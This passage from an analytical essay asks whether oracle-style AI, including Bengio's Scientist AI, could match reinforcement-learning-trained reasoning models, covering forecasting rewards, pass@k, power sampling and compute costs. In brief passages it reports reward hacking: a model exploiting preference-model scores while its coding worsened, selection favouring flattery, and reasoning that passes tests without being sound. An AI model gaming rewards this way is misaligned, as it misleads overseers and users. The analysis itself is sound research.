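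On ArenaHard, where another model judges answers to open-ended requests, R1-Zero scored 32 points below V3. Rewards for correct answers had made it very good at mathematics problems, but its answers to ordinary requests were often hard to read. R1's last stage of training, which added rewards from a model of human preferences, raised its ArenaHard score from 75.6 to 92.3. This is also outcome-based reinforcement learning, but the outcome is the preference model's score. DeepSeek used those rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training taught the model to exploit the preference scores. In one run, those scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming.

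### Forecasting

Forecasts lie between these cases. A program can check them eventually, but a single event says little about whether a probability was good. Developers usually score forecasts with a rule such as the Brier score, $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time gives 0.25. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

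$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term is zero when the forecast is exactly right, so the most accurate probability scores best on average. The second term comes from chance, and no training can remove it.

The luck makes learning slow. Suppose the blood-pressure drug has a 0.3 chance of success, and the model makes one forecast of 0.3 and another of 0.1. The forecast of 0.3 has the better expected score, 0.21 against 0.25 (lower is better). But 70% of the time the drug fails, and the forecast of 0.1 scores better (0.01 against 0.09). The better forecast comes out ahead only over many questions, because its score is slightly worse when the drug fails and much better when it succeeds. With only two attempts in a group, dividing by the standard deviation would turn the better score into +1 and the worse into −1, whatever the margin. The forecast of 0.1 would then come out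 ahead on average, and the model would learn to be overconfident. Leaving out the division, as Liu and colleagues proposed, solves the problem in this example.

Training on outcomes seems to help. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes models trained on 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic questions, with news articles from before each prediction date. Averaging the forecasts of seven trained models gave a Brier score of 0.190, clearly better than much larger frontier models of the time. Some of that advantage may come from averaging, which tends to improve even untrained forecasters' predictions.

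More recent forecasters also do their own research. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and let it search for material published before each question's cutoff. Its calibration (how well its probabilities match actual frequencies) improved by 30–40%, and its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score (lower is better), against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. That difference is practically a tie on so few questions, but the result is still impressive for a model that uses only 3 billion of its weights at a time. The researchers report that its lead was widest on questions where the market was undecided.

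These results don't show that good forecasting requires rewards. The larger models in the comparisons also had plenty of reinforcement learning, though not necessarily on forecasts. A better test would compare the trained model with the same model without the forecasting training, using equal computation and a good prompt. *Future-as-Label* (2026) includes similar comparisons, with the untrained model and with an average of several forecasts. Practice with news stories might also help regardless of the outcomes. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) separates the two effects by adding a control in which a copy of the model trains on randomised outcomes. Without such controls, it is hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from learning about the world.

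The supply of questions also limits this training. A model that can search the web might look up the answer to an old question, so *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) kept only market questions that resolved after the model had made its attempts. Its reinforcement learning used just 680 questions. Developers can get many more by having language models write questions from news articles. *AlphaBet* (2026) used 52,183 of these for one comparison model, with outcomes from a period of about seven months. But this works only for events that resolve soon. A question about the state of the world in 2036 gives no reward until 2036, and forecasters trained on this year's elections and share prices may not be much better at answering it.

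### Research judgement

Research is harder still to reward, because often nobody can say in advance what a good result would look like. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers trained Faraday, a model with 27 billion weights that directs a much larger coding agent, OpenAI's Codex. Each task gives Faraday a scientific paper with one figure removed, and an hour to rerun enough of the experiment to reproduce the figure. An AI judge then inspects the code and the result, and marks them on criteria such as whether the experiment really tests the paper's claim and whether Faraday cheated. The researchers used a version of GRPO with the average of three such judgements as the reward, so this was outcome-based reinforcement learning without a verifiable reward.

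Before this training, the same model with the same coding tool was the weakest system tested. Afterwards it beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and standalone Codex on 73% of tasks from machine learning, the field it had trained on, and on 60% of tasks from scientific fields it had not trained on. Having an AI rewrite Codex's instructions 24 times, based on earlier results, hardly narrowed the gap. So for this kind of work, training with rewards produced gains that better prompts did not.

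Faraday's measured advantage depends on the judge, which supplied both the rewards and the test scores. The team checked the judge against human experts on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The judge's agreement with the experts was 0.19, while the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.30. These were difficult cases, chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed about them. In another check, experts preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases, but the team had picked cases in which the judge already strongly favoured Faraday. The training probably did improve the research, but it is hard to measure by how much. The task was also limited to reproducing a known figure in an hour, which is very different from deciding which question is worth a year's work.

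Other developers avoid such rewards where they don't trust them. For tasks such as scientific research and long game-development projects, Xiaomi trained teacher models on demonstrations and had MiMo-V2.6 learn from those teachers. DeepSeek used human-annotated examples instead for tasks without a reliable reward. At least for these models, answer quality in these areas depends less on outcome-based reinforcement learning than it does in mathematics.

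### Where the premise holds

Premise 1 is true for questions that need many steps of reasoning and have answers a program can check. It is less true for science questions with settled answers, and false for simple recall. It is plausible for forecasts of near-term events, since small models improve when they train on outcomes, but nobody has shown that other methods couldn't do as well. For open-ended research judgement, Faraday is only a promising first result.

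Most real questions combine several of these. To estimate how likely the blood-pressure drug is to succeed, an answerer has to recall what happened to similar drugs, work out whether the planned trial is large enough to detect the effect, and judge how far to trust the small early trials. An oracle built on a base model should be nearly as good at the first task as an answerer trained by reinforcement learning. It may be well behind on the second, although a statistics program could do much of the calculation. The third task may matter most for the final probability, and it is where the advantage of reinforcement learning is least certain.

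## Could a model without that training match the answers by spending more compute?

A base model that solves a problem once in twenty tries already has some ability to solve it. If reinforcement learning mainly makes such rare successes common, the builder of an oracle could skip the training and instead spend more compute letting the base model try each question many times. This works only if a right answer turns up within an affordable number of attempts and somebody can recognise it.

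### How many attempts a base model needs

To find out whether a right answer turns up at all, researchers use *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a particular problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that is right 5% of the time has a 96% chance of getting at least one right answer in 64 tries. Pass@1 is the model's average score.

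Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards. For mathematics, they mostly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, on six problem sets ranging from school arithmetic to AIME 2024. The trained models did better on a single attempt, in some cases by nearly 30 points. But as the number of attempts per problem rose into the tens and hundreds, and on some tests to 1,024, the base models overtook them on every set. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. Programming and visual problems showed the same pattern, although the starting models for those had already had some post-training.

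The researchers concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and doesn't teach it new ones. The model even seems to lose some of the solutions it had. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Some of the base models' correct answers could be lucky guesses. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Among the hardest AIME problems that the base model ever got right, they found at least one valid solution in five of six clear cases. In a set of easier problems, they found one in 24 of 25. Programs also rarely pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing probably inflates the base models' scores somewhat, but it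 doesn't explain the whole pattern.

A more recent experiment allows a rough estimate of the price. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. These are the percentages each version solved at least once:

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
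| Base model | 10.3 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |

The base model needed about four attempts to match one attempt by the trained model, and about sixteen to match four. Its attempts were also only half as long, at about 3,200 tokens against 6,500. If somebody could always pick out a right answer, then, the base model would need only about twice as much computation to match a single attempt by the trained model. (The tie at 256 attempts is less informative, because random guessing alone would score about 23% there.)

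That penalty is small, but the model was also small, and reinforcement learning only doubled its score. Training raised R1-Zero's AIME score fivefold. Without such scores from the leading companies, outsiders can't make the same table for the strongest models.

### When training adds something new

Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base version could do. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which describes both sides of the dispute, cites ProRL as evidence for this view. ProRL, a 2025 experiment with unusually long training, expanded the model's abilities on tasks where the base model was weak, such as puzzles built from letters on a grid. *RL Grokking Recipe* also introduces families of artificial problems that require strategies the model would not have seen in its earlier training. After reinforcement learning in stages, a model solved one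 of these families completely.

The stages matter because GRPO provides no training signal on a problem if every attempt fails, so the model needs help reaching its first success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses a teacher for this. The method uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the edge of the model's ability, gives the model guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. But some of the new ability may come from the teacher, since Yue and colleagues also found that imitating a stronger model's reasoning expands the range of problems a model can solve.

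Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to combine skills it already has, as Lifan Yuan and co-workers argued in a 2025 paper that Zhang and colleagues cite. A model that can carry out operations f and g separately may learn to apply f to the result of g.

When a problem takes many steps, the line between adding ability and eliciting it blurs. Suppose a base model takes the right step half the time. It will solve a ten-step problem about once in a thousand attempts, which is within the range of these experiments, but a forty-step problem only about once in a trillion. If training raises the chance of a right step to 95%, the model solves the forty-step problem 13% of the time. It has learned no step that it couldn't take before, but in practice this is as good as a new ability, because no oracle builder could have run a trillion attempts.

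Zhang and colleagues' main experiment is consistent with this. They let the base model write each answer, but wherever the trained model preferred a different next token, they used that token instead. They replaced only about 4% of tokens this way and recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, more than the trained model did. In this case, reinforcement learning contributed a small number of good decisions per answer, and their effects accumulated.

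An oracle can't use the mixture, because the mixture needs the trained model at every step, but the oracle's builder could try to imitate those decisions another way. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model always does, raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%, more than a third of the whole improvement, without running the trained model. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the trained model's habit of checking itself, cut the score to 4.5%. The word helps only when there is a mistake to notice, and otherwise interrupts the reasoning. Simple prompts are worth trying, though the researchers knew to try "Alright" only because they had a trained model to study.

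The two camps disagree less than it seems. Ordinary reinforcement learning on short problems mostly makes models more reliable at problems they can already solve, and extra attempts can replace it. On long problems, extra attempts soon stop being a workable substitute. Epoch AI likewise notes that more reinforcement learning has let models do tasks, including many long software tasks, that they could not do before, however much computation they used when answering. It adds that the training does this largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which fits the forty-step example.

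### Choosing one answer

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the model's k attempts is right, but a user wants one answer. If the model is right 5% of the time, picking one of its 64 attempts at random still gives a right answer only 5% of the time.

For some questions, a program can check the answer by testing whether code works, whether a number solves an equation, or whether a formal proof is valid. An oracle can then sample answers until one passes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes AlphaCode, an early programming system that wrote a large number of programs, ran them, and used their behaviour to narrow them down to a few. According to the survey, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts. Each further gain of the same size therefore takes several times as many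 attempts as the one before. In Zhang and colleagues' table, for example, every quadrupling of attempts added ten points or somewhat more.

A checker that makes mistakes is much less useful, especially on hard problems. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also a share $f$ of the wrong ones. An answer that it accepts is then right with probability

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

With $p$ = 5% and $f$ = 1%, 84% of the answers that pass the checker are right, a great improvement. With $p$ = 0.1% and the same checker, only 9% are right, because the wrong answers that pass far outnumber the right ones. Sampling more doesn't raise this share, so a weak model with many attempts needs a better checker than a strong model with few. And if the checker is a model of what people like to hear, picking the highest-scoring answer favours flattery even without training.

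Without a checker, the usual method is to take the most common answer. This works well when the wrong answers are scattered. If the right answer comes up 5% of the time and no wrong one more than 1%, then in a thousand attempts the right one gets about 50 votes, and no other answer is likely to get even half as many. But suppose a common mistake leads 20% of attempts to the same wrong answer. In 64 attempts, that answer gets about 13 votes and the right one about 3, and adding more attempts makes the wrong answer more certain to win.

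Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a base model's right answers are often outnumbered by a wrong one. In 16 attempts per problem, the base model found the right answer to 36 of the 120 AIME problems, but the right answer was the most common one for only 20 of the 120, or 16.7%. A single attempt by the trained model was right 19.3% of the time on average, so the base model did slightly worse with about eight times as many tokens. Taking the trained model's most common answer raised its score to 25.8%.

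In the same experiment, the base model needed about twice the computation to match the trained model when a perfect checker picked from its answers, but even eight times wasn't enough when the answer was chosen only by vote. With voting, no amount of extra computation would fix the problems where a wrong answer was popular.

Unfortunately, oracles would be most useful for questions without a checker. Nobody can check 64 forecasts about a new blood-pressure drug until the trial is over. An oracle could average the 64 probabilities, which would remove some of the random variation. But if most of what people write about new drugs is too hopeful, a base model that imitates this writing will be too hopeful on average, and averaging more forecasts won't correct that bias.

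Reinforcement learning resembles repeated sampling in that it also needs a checker, but it needs one only during training. Afterwards, the model can answer questions that have no checker. R1-Zero's improvement in science after training mostly on mathematics, code and logic may be an example. An oracle that relies on repeated sampling needs the checker for every question.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

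Another way to use more compute is to improve each answer. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) does this without training or a checker, using only the probabilities the base model assigns to text.

A language model gives every complete answer $x$ a probability $p(x)$, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Normal sampling draws answers in proportion to $p(x)$. Karan and Du draw them in proportion to $p(x)^\alpha$, which they call the power distribution, and found that $\alpha = 4$ worked best. With that value, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This should improve accuracy if the base model's more probable answers are more often right.

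Low-temperature sampling is an older, simpler way to make output more predictable. It raises the probability of each next token to a power as the model writes. The two methods are easy to confuse but can give opposite results. Suppose a solution can start with "Let" or "Since". The model gives "Let" a probability of 0.4, and only one continuation follows it. It gives "Since" a probability of 0.6, but three equally likely continuations follow it, so each complete answer starting with "Since" has a probability of 0.2.

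- Low temperature compares the first words, $0.4^4$ against $0.6^4$, and picks "Let" 16% of the time.
- The power distribution compares complete answers, $0.4^4$ against $3 \times 0.2^4$, and picks "Let" 84% of the time.

Low-temperature sampling favours a likely first step even if no complete answer that follows from it is very likely, whereas the power distribution favours a first step that leads to at least one very likely complete answer.

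Nobody can list all possible answers to work out these probabilities exactly, so Karan and Du approximate them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics. It goes like this:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the old text $x$ with the new text $x'$ and keeps the new one with probability

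$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')^{\alpha}\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^{\alpha}\, q(x' \mid x)}\right\},$$

where $q(x' \mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ when the current text is $x$. The $q$ terms correct for the fact that some rewrites come up more often than others.

4. After ten such rewrites, the model adds another block and the process repeats. Later rewrites can start anywhere, including in earlier blocks.

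With enough rewrites, the text that comes out follows the power distribution. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with one final answer per question, Karan and Du report these percentages:

| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

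Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning in mathematics and science and beat it in programming, even though it uses no information about whether an answer is right. But the reinforcement learning model was trained only on mathematics, so the programming result shows little about what training on code would have achieved. Sampling at low temperature, which needs no extra compute, already provided two thirds of the improvement in mathematics.

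Power sampling took 8.84 times as many tokens as normal sampling for answers that averaged 679 tokens. The multiplier grows with answer length because each rewrite replaces, on average, half of the text so far. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the trained model's answers averaged 6,500 tokens. By Karan and Du's formula, with the same settings, power sampling would take about 85 times as many tokens as normal sampling to produce an answer of that length.

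Several 2026 papers have made the method faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) proves that sampling from the power distribution is equivalent to low-temperature sampling with a correction for how promising the rest of the text looks after each possible token. Estimating the correction from a few trial continuations cuts the waiting time to less than a tenth of the original method's. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy to the original at 7 to 40 times the speed. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) concentrates the rewriting where the model is uncertain what to write next. Some of the speedup comes from doing work in parallel, which reduces waiting time more than it reduces computation.

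Accuracy may be a bigger problem than speed. Zhang and colleagues tried the original method at $\alpha = 4$ on harder problems. On AIME 2024, it scored 9.6% with the 4-billion-parameter model, against 10.0% for normal sampling. On AIME 2025, it scored 13.8% against 9.6%, but taking the most likely token at every step scored 13.3%. With a model twice the size, it scored below both alternatives in both years. Long answers also got stuck in repetition about twice as often, probably because the method favors predictable text and loops are very predictable.

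Even on MATH-500, Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning across three models, compared with 87% in Karan and Du's results for the Qwen mathematics model. Part of the difference arises because Zhang and colleagues' baseline was sampling at a fairly low temperature, so their figures exclude what low temperature achieves alone. Measured from the low-temperature row in the table above, Karan and Du's figure would be 61%. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the choice of models and from different training.

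The method also combines poorly with voting. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, replaced normal samples with power samples before taking a vote of eight, and accuracy fell in seven of nine tests, by up to 18.5 points. The "Let" and "Since" example shows how this can happen. If all three "Since" solutions reach the right answer by different routes and the "Let" solution makes a common mistake, the right answer gets 60% of the votes with normal sampling and wins. After sharpening, it gets 16%. Several independent solutions that reach the same answer are good evidence for it, and sharpening each solution separately discards that evidence. Yang and colleagues propose a gentler form of sharpening that ranks the answers to each question and limits the boost to the top ones. In their tests, this beat normal voting with the same amount of compute.

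Sharpening closes much of the gap between an oracle and an RL-trained answerer on moderately hard questions. But when the base model's most likely line of reasoning is wrong, sharpening makes the mistake even more likely, and the user gets no warning.

### From a compute penalty to a delay

Where extra computation does produce the same answers, the penalty shrinks in importance as computation gets cheaper. If an oracle needs $C$ times as much spending per answer, and the cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of $r$ each year, the oracle will cost what its rival costs today after

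$$\frac{\log C}{\log r} \text{ years.}$$

In a study for Epoch AI, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated $r$ from the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that the cost fell 13-fold per year. At that rate, falling costs would offset a tenfold penalty in about 11 months and the twofold penalty from the AIME table in about three. Even the 85-fold penalty for a long answer with the original power sampling would take less than two years to offset. Measured as a delay, the penalty for giving up reinforcement learning seems quite bearable.

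The delay depends heavily on the rate, though. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and only 4.7-fold two years later. A tenfold penalty would take six months to disappear at the faster rate and eighteen at the slower one. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) vary even more. One is a yearly fall of 3.23-fold for AIME 2024 and 24.5-fold for an easier mathematics test, and another is a fall in token prices of between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) adjusted posted prices for model quality and found that they only about halved each year, which would stretch the delay to three years. Zhu also found that the buyer's price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens as tokens got cheaper. Roodman and Bye's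 method is more relevant to an oracle's builder, because they hold the score fixed and look for the cheapest way to reach it. But they measure prices, and they suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance. The part of the fall that comes from a shrinking premium doesn't make an oracle's computation cheaper.

The 13-fold rate may not apply to oracles for a more serious reason. Epoch AI attributes part of the fall to distillation from frontier models, and part to training that makes models reason more concisely. In current practice, both rely on reinforcement learning at some stage. An oracle's builder who avoids it can still use better chips, better pre-training and more efficient software, but nobody has measured how much each source contributes. Suppose, for illustration, that these permitted sources cut costs 3.6-fold a year, and that better reinforcement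 learning and distillation cut them another 3.6-fold, for a total of about 13-fold. The builder would get only the first 3.6-fold cut, so the tenfold penalty would equal a delay of about 22 months instead of 11.

The penalty may also grow. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, but by only 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. If both trends continued for two years from an equal start, the second group would be 16 points behind, or about 14 months of frontier progress. These trends are at best a rough guide to oracles, because most models in the second group have had some reinforcement learning, they don't spend extra computation on each answer as an oracle could, and developers have had little reason to improve them. But the trends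 suggest that an oracle's builder should plan for a growing lag unless someone finds a better method than repeated sampling.

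## How would the Scientist AI reach good answers without reinforcement learning?

Repeated sampling and sharpening get better answers from a base model without changing it, whereas the Scientist AI would be trained differently. It would learn to estimate whether statements are true instead of predicting the next word, and it would reason through intermediate statements that it can score one at a time. If this gave answers as good as a reasoning model's using similar amounts of compute, premise 2 would be false. The Scientist AI is the most developed proposal of its kind, but so far it exists mainly as theory.

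### From raw text to statements

The design starts from the same raw text that language models learn from. Software first rewrites each item as a true statement, a step that Bengio and colleagues call contextualisation in their 2026 paper. It records measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as a "communication act", a record that a certain source said a certain thing at a certain time. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The training data would contain only the fact that the Society's website stated this in 2025. The system would have to work out from the rest of the data whether the Earth really accelerates upward.

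Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers can choose the format for a whole source or database at a time, rather than checking each claim, and that a small percentage of errors shouldn't make much difference. The facts are there mainly to teach the system the format. From theorems and programs, it learns how "X is true" differs from "someone said X". Users can then ask about politics or psychology in the factual format, even though the data contain very few verified facts about either.

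A format learned from mathematics might not keep its meaning in psychology. The 2026 design therefore requires that whenever the system explains why somebody claimed X, one of the candidate explanations is that X is true, so the system has to assign a probability to X every time it encounters the claim. If many people say that the Earth is flat, the system should find that a shared false belief explains the data better than a flat Earth does, because a flat Earth conflicts with so much other evidence.

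### One query from start to finish

The Predictor, written $Q$, takes a statement $y$ and some context $x$ and returns the probability that $y$ is true. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a perfect reasoner would give after seeing the whole dataset $D$. Such a reasoner considers every possible theory $T$ of how the world works and gives it a weight

$$P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-\ell(T)}\, P(D \mid T),$$

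where $\ell(T)$ is the length of the theory in bits and $P(D \mid T)$ measures how well it fits the data. If two theories fit equally well and one is 10 bits longer, the longer one gets about a thousandth of the weight. The answer to a question is the average of all the theories' answers, using these weights. Nobody can add up all possible theories, so a neural network learns to approximate the result.

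Bengio and colleagues use a mathematical conjecture as an example. The Predictor can answer immediately, which they compare to human intuition. It might give the conjecture a probability of 0.6. To improve on this, the system calls the Explainer, a second learned component that proposes intermediate statements relevant to the question. For a conjecture, these could make up a proof sketch. With invented numbers, it would go like this:

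1. The Explainer proposes a sketch in three steps: lemma A is true, lemma B follows from A, and the conjecture follows from B.
2. The Predictor gives each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps hold: 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98.
3. The system draws a truth value for each step from these probabilities, and the Predictor estimates the probability of the conjecture given those values.
4. The system repeats this with more draws, and perhaps with other sketches, and averages the results.

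All three steps hold with probability 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.84, in which case the conjecture is true. If any step fails, the conjecture might still be true for another reason, say with probability 0.4. The average therefore approaches 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.4, or about 0.90. The user gets this number along with the sketch, unless a separate check finds the answer too dangerous to release.

If the probabilities were perfect, the Explainer wouldn't change any answers, because the immediate answer would already account for every way the intermediate steps could turn out. An immediate answer of 0.6 and a reasoned answer of 0.9 to the same question can't both be right. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as an independent source of truth. Training also penalises inconsistencies between immediate and reasoned answers, which should gradually bring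 the immediate answers into line.

### Structured reasoning

The Explainer replaces a reasoning model's written reasoning. Outcome-based reinforcement learning can reinforce faulty steps that happen to lead to a right answer. In the Scientist AI, each step is a claim with its own probability, so a false step should count against the argument whatever the final answer is. This is the main reason Bengio is optimistic about capability. He told 80,000 Hours that current models' reasoning can contain "bullshit" that tends to pass the tests used in training.

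This would also address the main weakness of repeated sampling, which is that many questions have no checker. The Predictor would act as a checker for any statement in ordinary language. But the answers can be only as good as the Predictor's judgement of single steps, and small errors compound over many steps. For example, if it gives each of 20 steps a probability of 0.99 when the true figure is 0.95, the whole argument gets 0.82 instead of 0.36.

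A good checker is also not enough, because the Explainer has to find a good proof sketch first. Averaging doesn't help much if good sketches are rare. If 63 of the Explainer's 64 sketches are useless and leave the estimate at 0.6, while one excellent sketch raises it to 0.99, the average is still only 0.61. The system could avoid this by giving the Predictor all the sketches together, but the Explainer would still need to find a good one without using too much compute. Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved their model mostly through a small number of good decisions per answer. Choosing the right lemma is that kind of decision, and the Explainer would have to learn to do it without reinforcement learning.

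The 2026 paper describes what the Explainer must do but doesn't fully explain how to train it. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggested building on generative flow networks, which learn to produce each output with a probability proportional to its score. If there are two possible explanations, one scoring 3 and the other 1, the network learns to produce the higher-scoring one three quarters of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning would push it towards producing that one every time, even when the other is a serious possibility.

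An Explainer trained like this would still make attempts and learn from their scores, so on a broad definition this would be a kind of outcome-based reinforcement learning. The score would depend on how simple an explanation is and how well it fits a fixed dataset, not on what happens in the world after the system answers. Bengio says his design doesn't need reinforcement learning based on what happens afterwards. Learning from its own attempts is good for the Explainer's capability, because it might find steps that no person would have written. Hubinger and colleagues worried that a model which imitates human reasoning is limited to steps that suit humans, and this could partly solve that problem. However, the steps must still be statements in natural language, mathematics or code, and some useful moves in reasoning, such as "try a smaller case", are neither true nor false.

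### A model of the world

The 2025 version of the design gave a larger role to a separate world model, which proposed cause-and-effect theories and used the data to weigh them. A second part, the "inference machine", answered questions. It could learn largely from synthetic data (cases made up by the world model).

Bengio and colleagues use wet grass to illustrate why this is useful. It is easy to say how likely the grass is to get wet if it rains, but harder to say how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet, because sprinklers and snow also wet the grass. A world model that answers the first question can help answer the second. Suppose it rains on 20% of mornings, rain wets the grass 90% of the time, and something else wets it on 10% of dry mornings. In 1,000 simulated mornings, the grass is wet on 180 rainy ones and 80 dry ones. A network trained on these simulations will learn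 that when the grass is wet, the probability that it rained is about 69%.

Working through all possible causes for every new question would be slow. The network does most of this work once, during training, and can then answer quickly. This is called amortised inference because it spreads the computation used in training over all later questions. The network can also use extra computation on a hard question, which the Explainer now handles.

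In the same paper, Bengio and colleagues compare the world to Go. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well requires a large neural network. AlphaGo's self-play games were synthetic data generated from those rules. They think the world is similar, because the laws of physics are short but working out their implications for a large molecule takes enormous computation. If so, a system needs only enough real data to find the right theories, and can generate the rest of its training data from them. They argue that current models learn inefficiently, since people write about as well as ChatGPT after reading far less.

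The analogy is weaker than it looks because Go's rules are known exactly, so every generated game is a real game of Go. A world model has to learn its rules. If it wrongly represents a class of drugs as harmless, the drugs will harm none of its simulated patients, and more computation will only reinforce the mistake in the network. Considering several theories reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this type have generally been less successful when the model must be learned. AlphaGo's self-play also rewarded winning, so the most famous success of training on generated data relied on reinforcement learning.

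Bengio also argues that cause-and-effect theories should stay more accurate when circumstances change. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to their fitter patients, who then live longer. A model that learns only the correlation will predict long lives for everyone who takes the drug, and will be wrong when doctors start giving it to frail patients. It would avoid this mistake if it had learned what the drug does to the body. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that there is good scientific evidence that models generalise better when they use causal structure.

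This is a good reason to want causal knowledge, but not much evidence that the Scientist AI would have more of it than a language model, which is also trained on textbooks and the results of drug trials. Records of who took the drug and how long they lived may fit several causal theories equally well. A good Bayesian predictor will then divide its probability among them, which accurately reflects the evidence but leaves the doctor unsure whether to prescribe the drug. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the relevant methods only in narrow domains, on theories short enough for a network much smaller than frontier models to write out.

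### The same networks and data

Third, the Scientist AI can use the same neural networks, basic training method and raw data as other models, so Bengio doesn't expect it to cost much more. Any improvements companies find in memory or efficiency should carry over. He describes the training as closer to pre-training than to reinforcement learning, and pre-training is known to work on a very large scale.

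The 2026 paper also argues that contextualisation loses no information. It only adds information about sources, and next-word prediction can be restated as a question about truth. For each possible next word, one can ask the Predictor for the probability that the text continues with that word. Together, these probabilities are exactly what a language model would output. A Predictor that does well on its own task therefore also has the information needed to predict text. Bengio and colleagues call this an engineering requirement and say they have not tested whether current training methods meet it.

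Even if they do, the argument shows only that a Scientist AI could match a base model, and it would be competing with reasoning models. Given how much reinforcement learning improved DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mathematics, a Scientist AI that only matched a base model would be far behind, and the Explainer would have to close that gap.

The Scientist AI could perhaps learn some of this from other AIs. Bengio said it can train on records of what any agent did and what happened next, and it can accept a computer-checked proof as fact, whoever found it. It might learn a lot from proofs by reasoning models. As with distillation, though, someone would first have to build those models with reinforcement learning, and the Scientist AI would probably remain somewhat behind them.

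Programs are a better source of hard facts, because builders can produce as many as they like and run them to get outputs that nobody can dispute. Bengio calls them the most important source. If the Scientist AI can match reasoning models early in any area, it may be in mathematics and programming. But reinforcement learning also works best in those areas, so the competition there is strongest.

### What the accuracy guarantees cover

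In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor gets closer to the Bayesian posterior as computation grows, and that the posterior improves as data grow. Assuming this convergence, they also prove that the Predictor becomes vanishingly unlikely to be nearly certain of something when the posterior is not. Reasoning models have no comparable guarantee.

But the results hold only in the limit, and the paper leaves corrections for finite data and computation to later work. Premise 2 is about the quality of answers produced with a similar amount of computation. The theorem would hold whether the method needed twice as much computation as a reasoning model to match it or a million times as much.

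A predictor can also avoid false certainty without being informative. If 30% of new drugs succeed, a predictor that assigns every drug a 0.3 chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help a company choose between two drugs. When Wiblin asked whether the system might fail to generalise from the hard sciences to subjects such as psychology, Bengio answered that it would then give probabilities far from 0 and 1. He prefers this to the overconfidence of current models on safety grounds, but it would make the answers less informative, and nobody knows how many questions it would affect.

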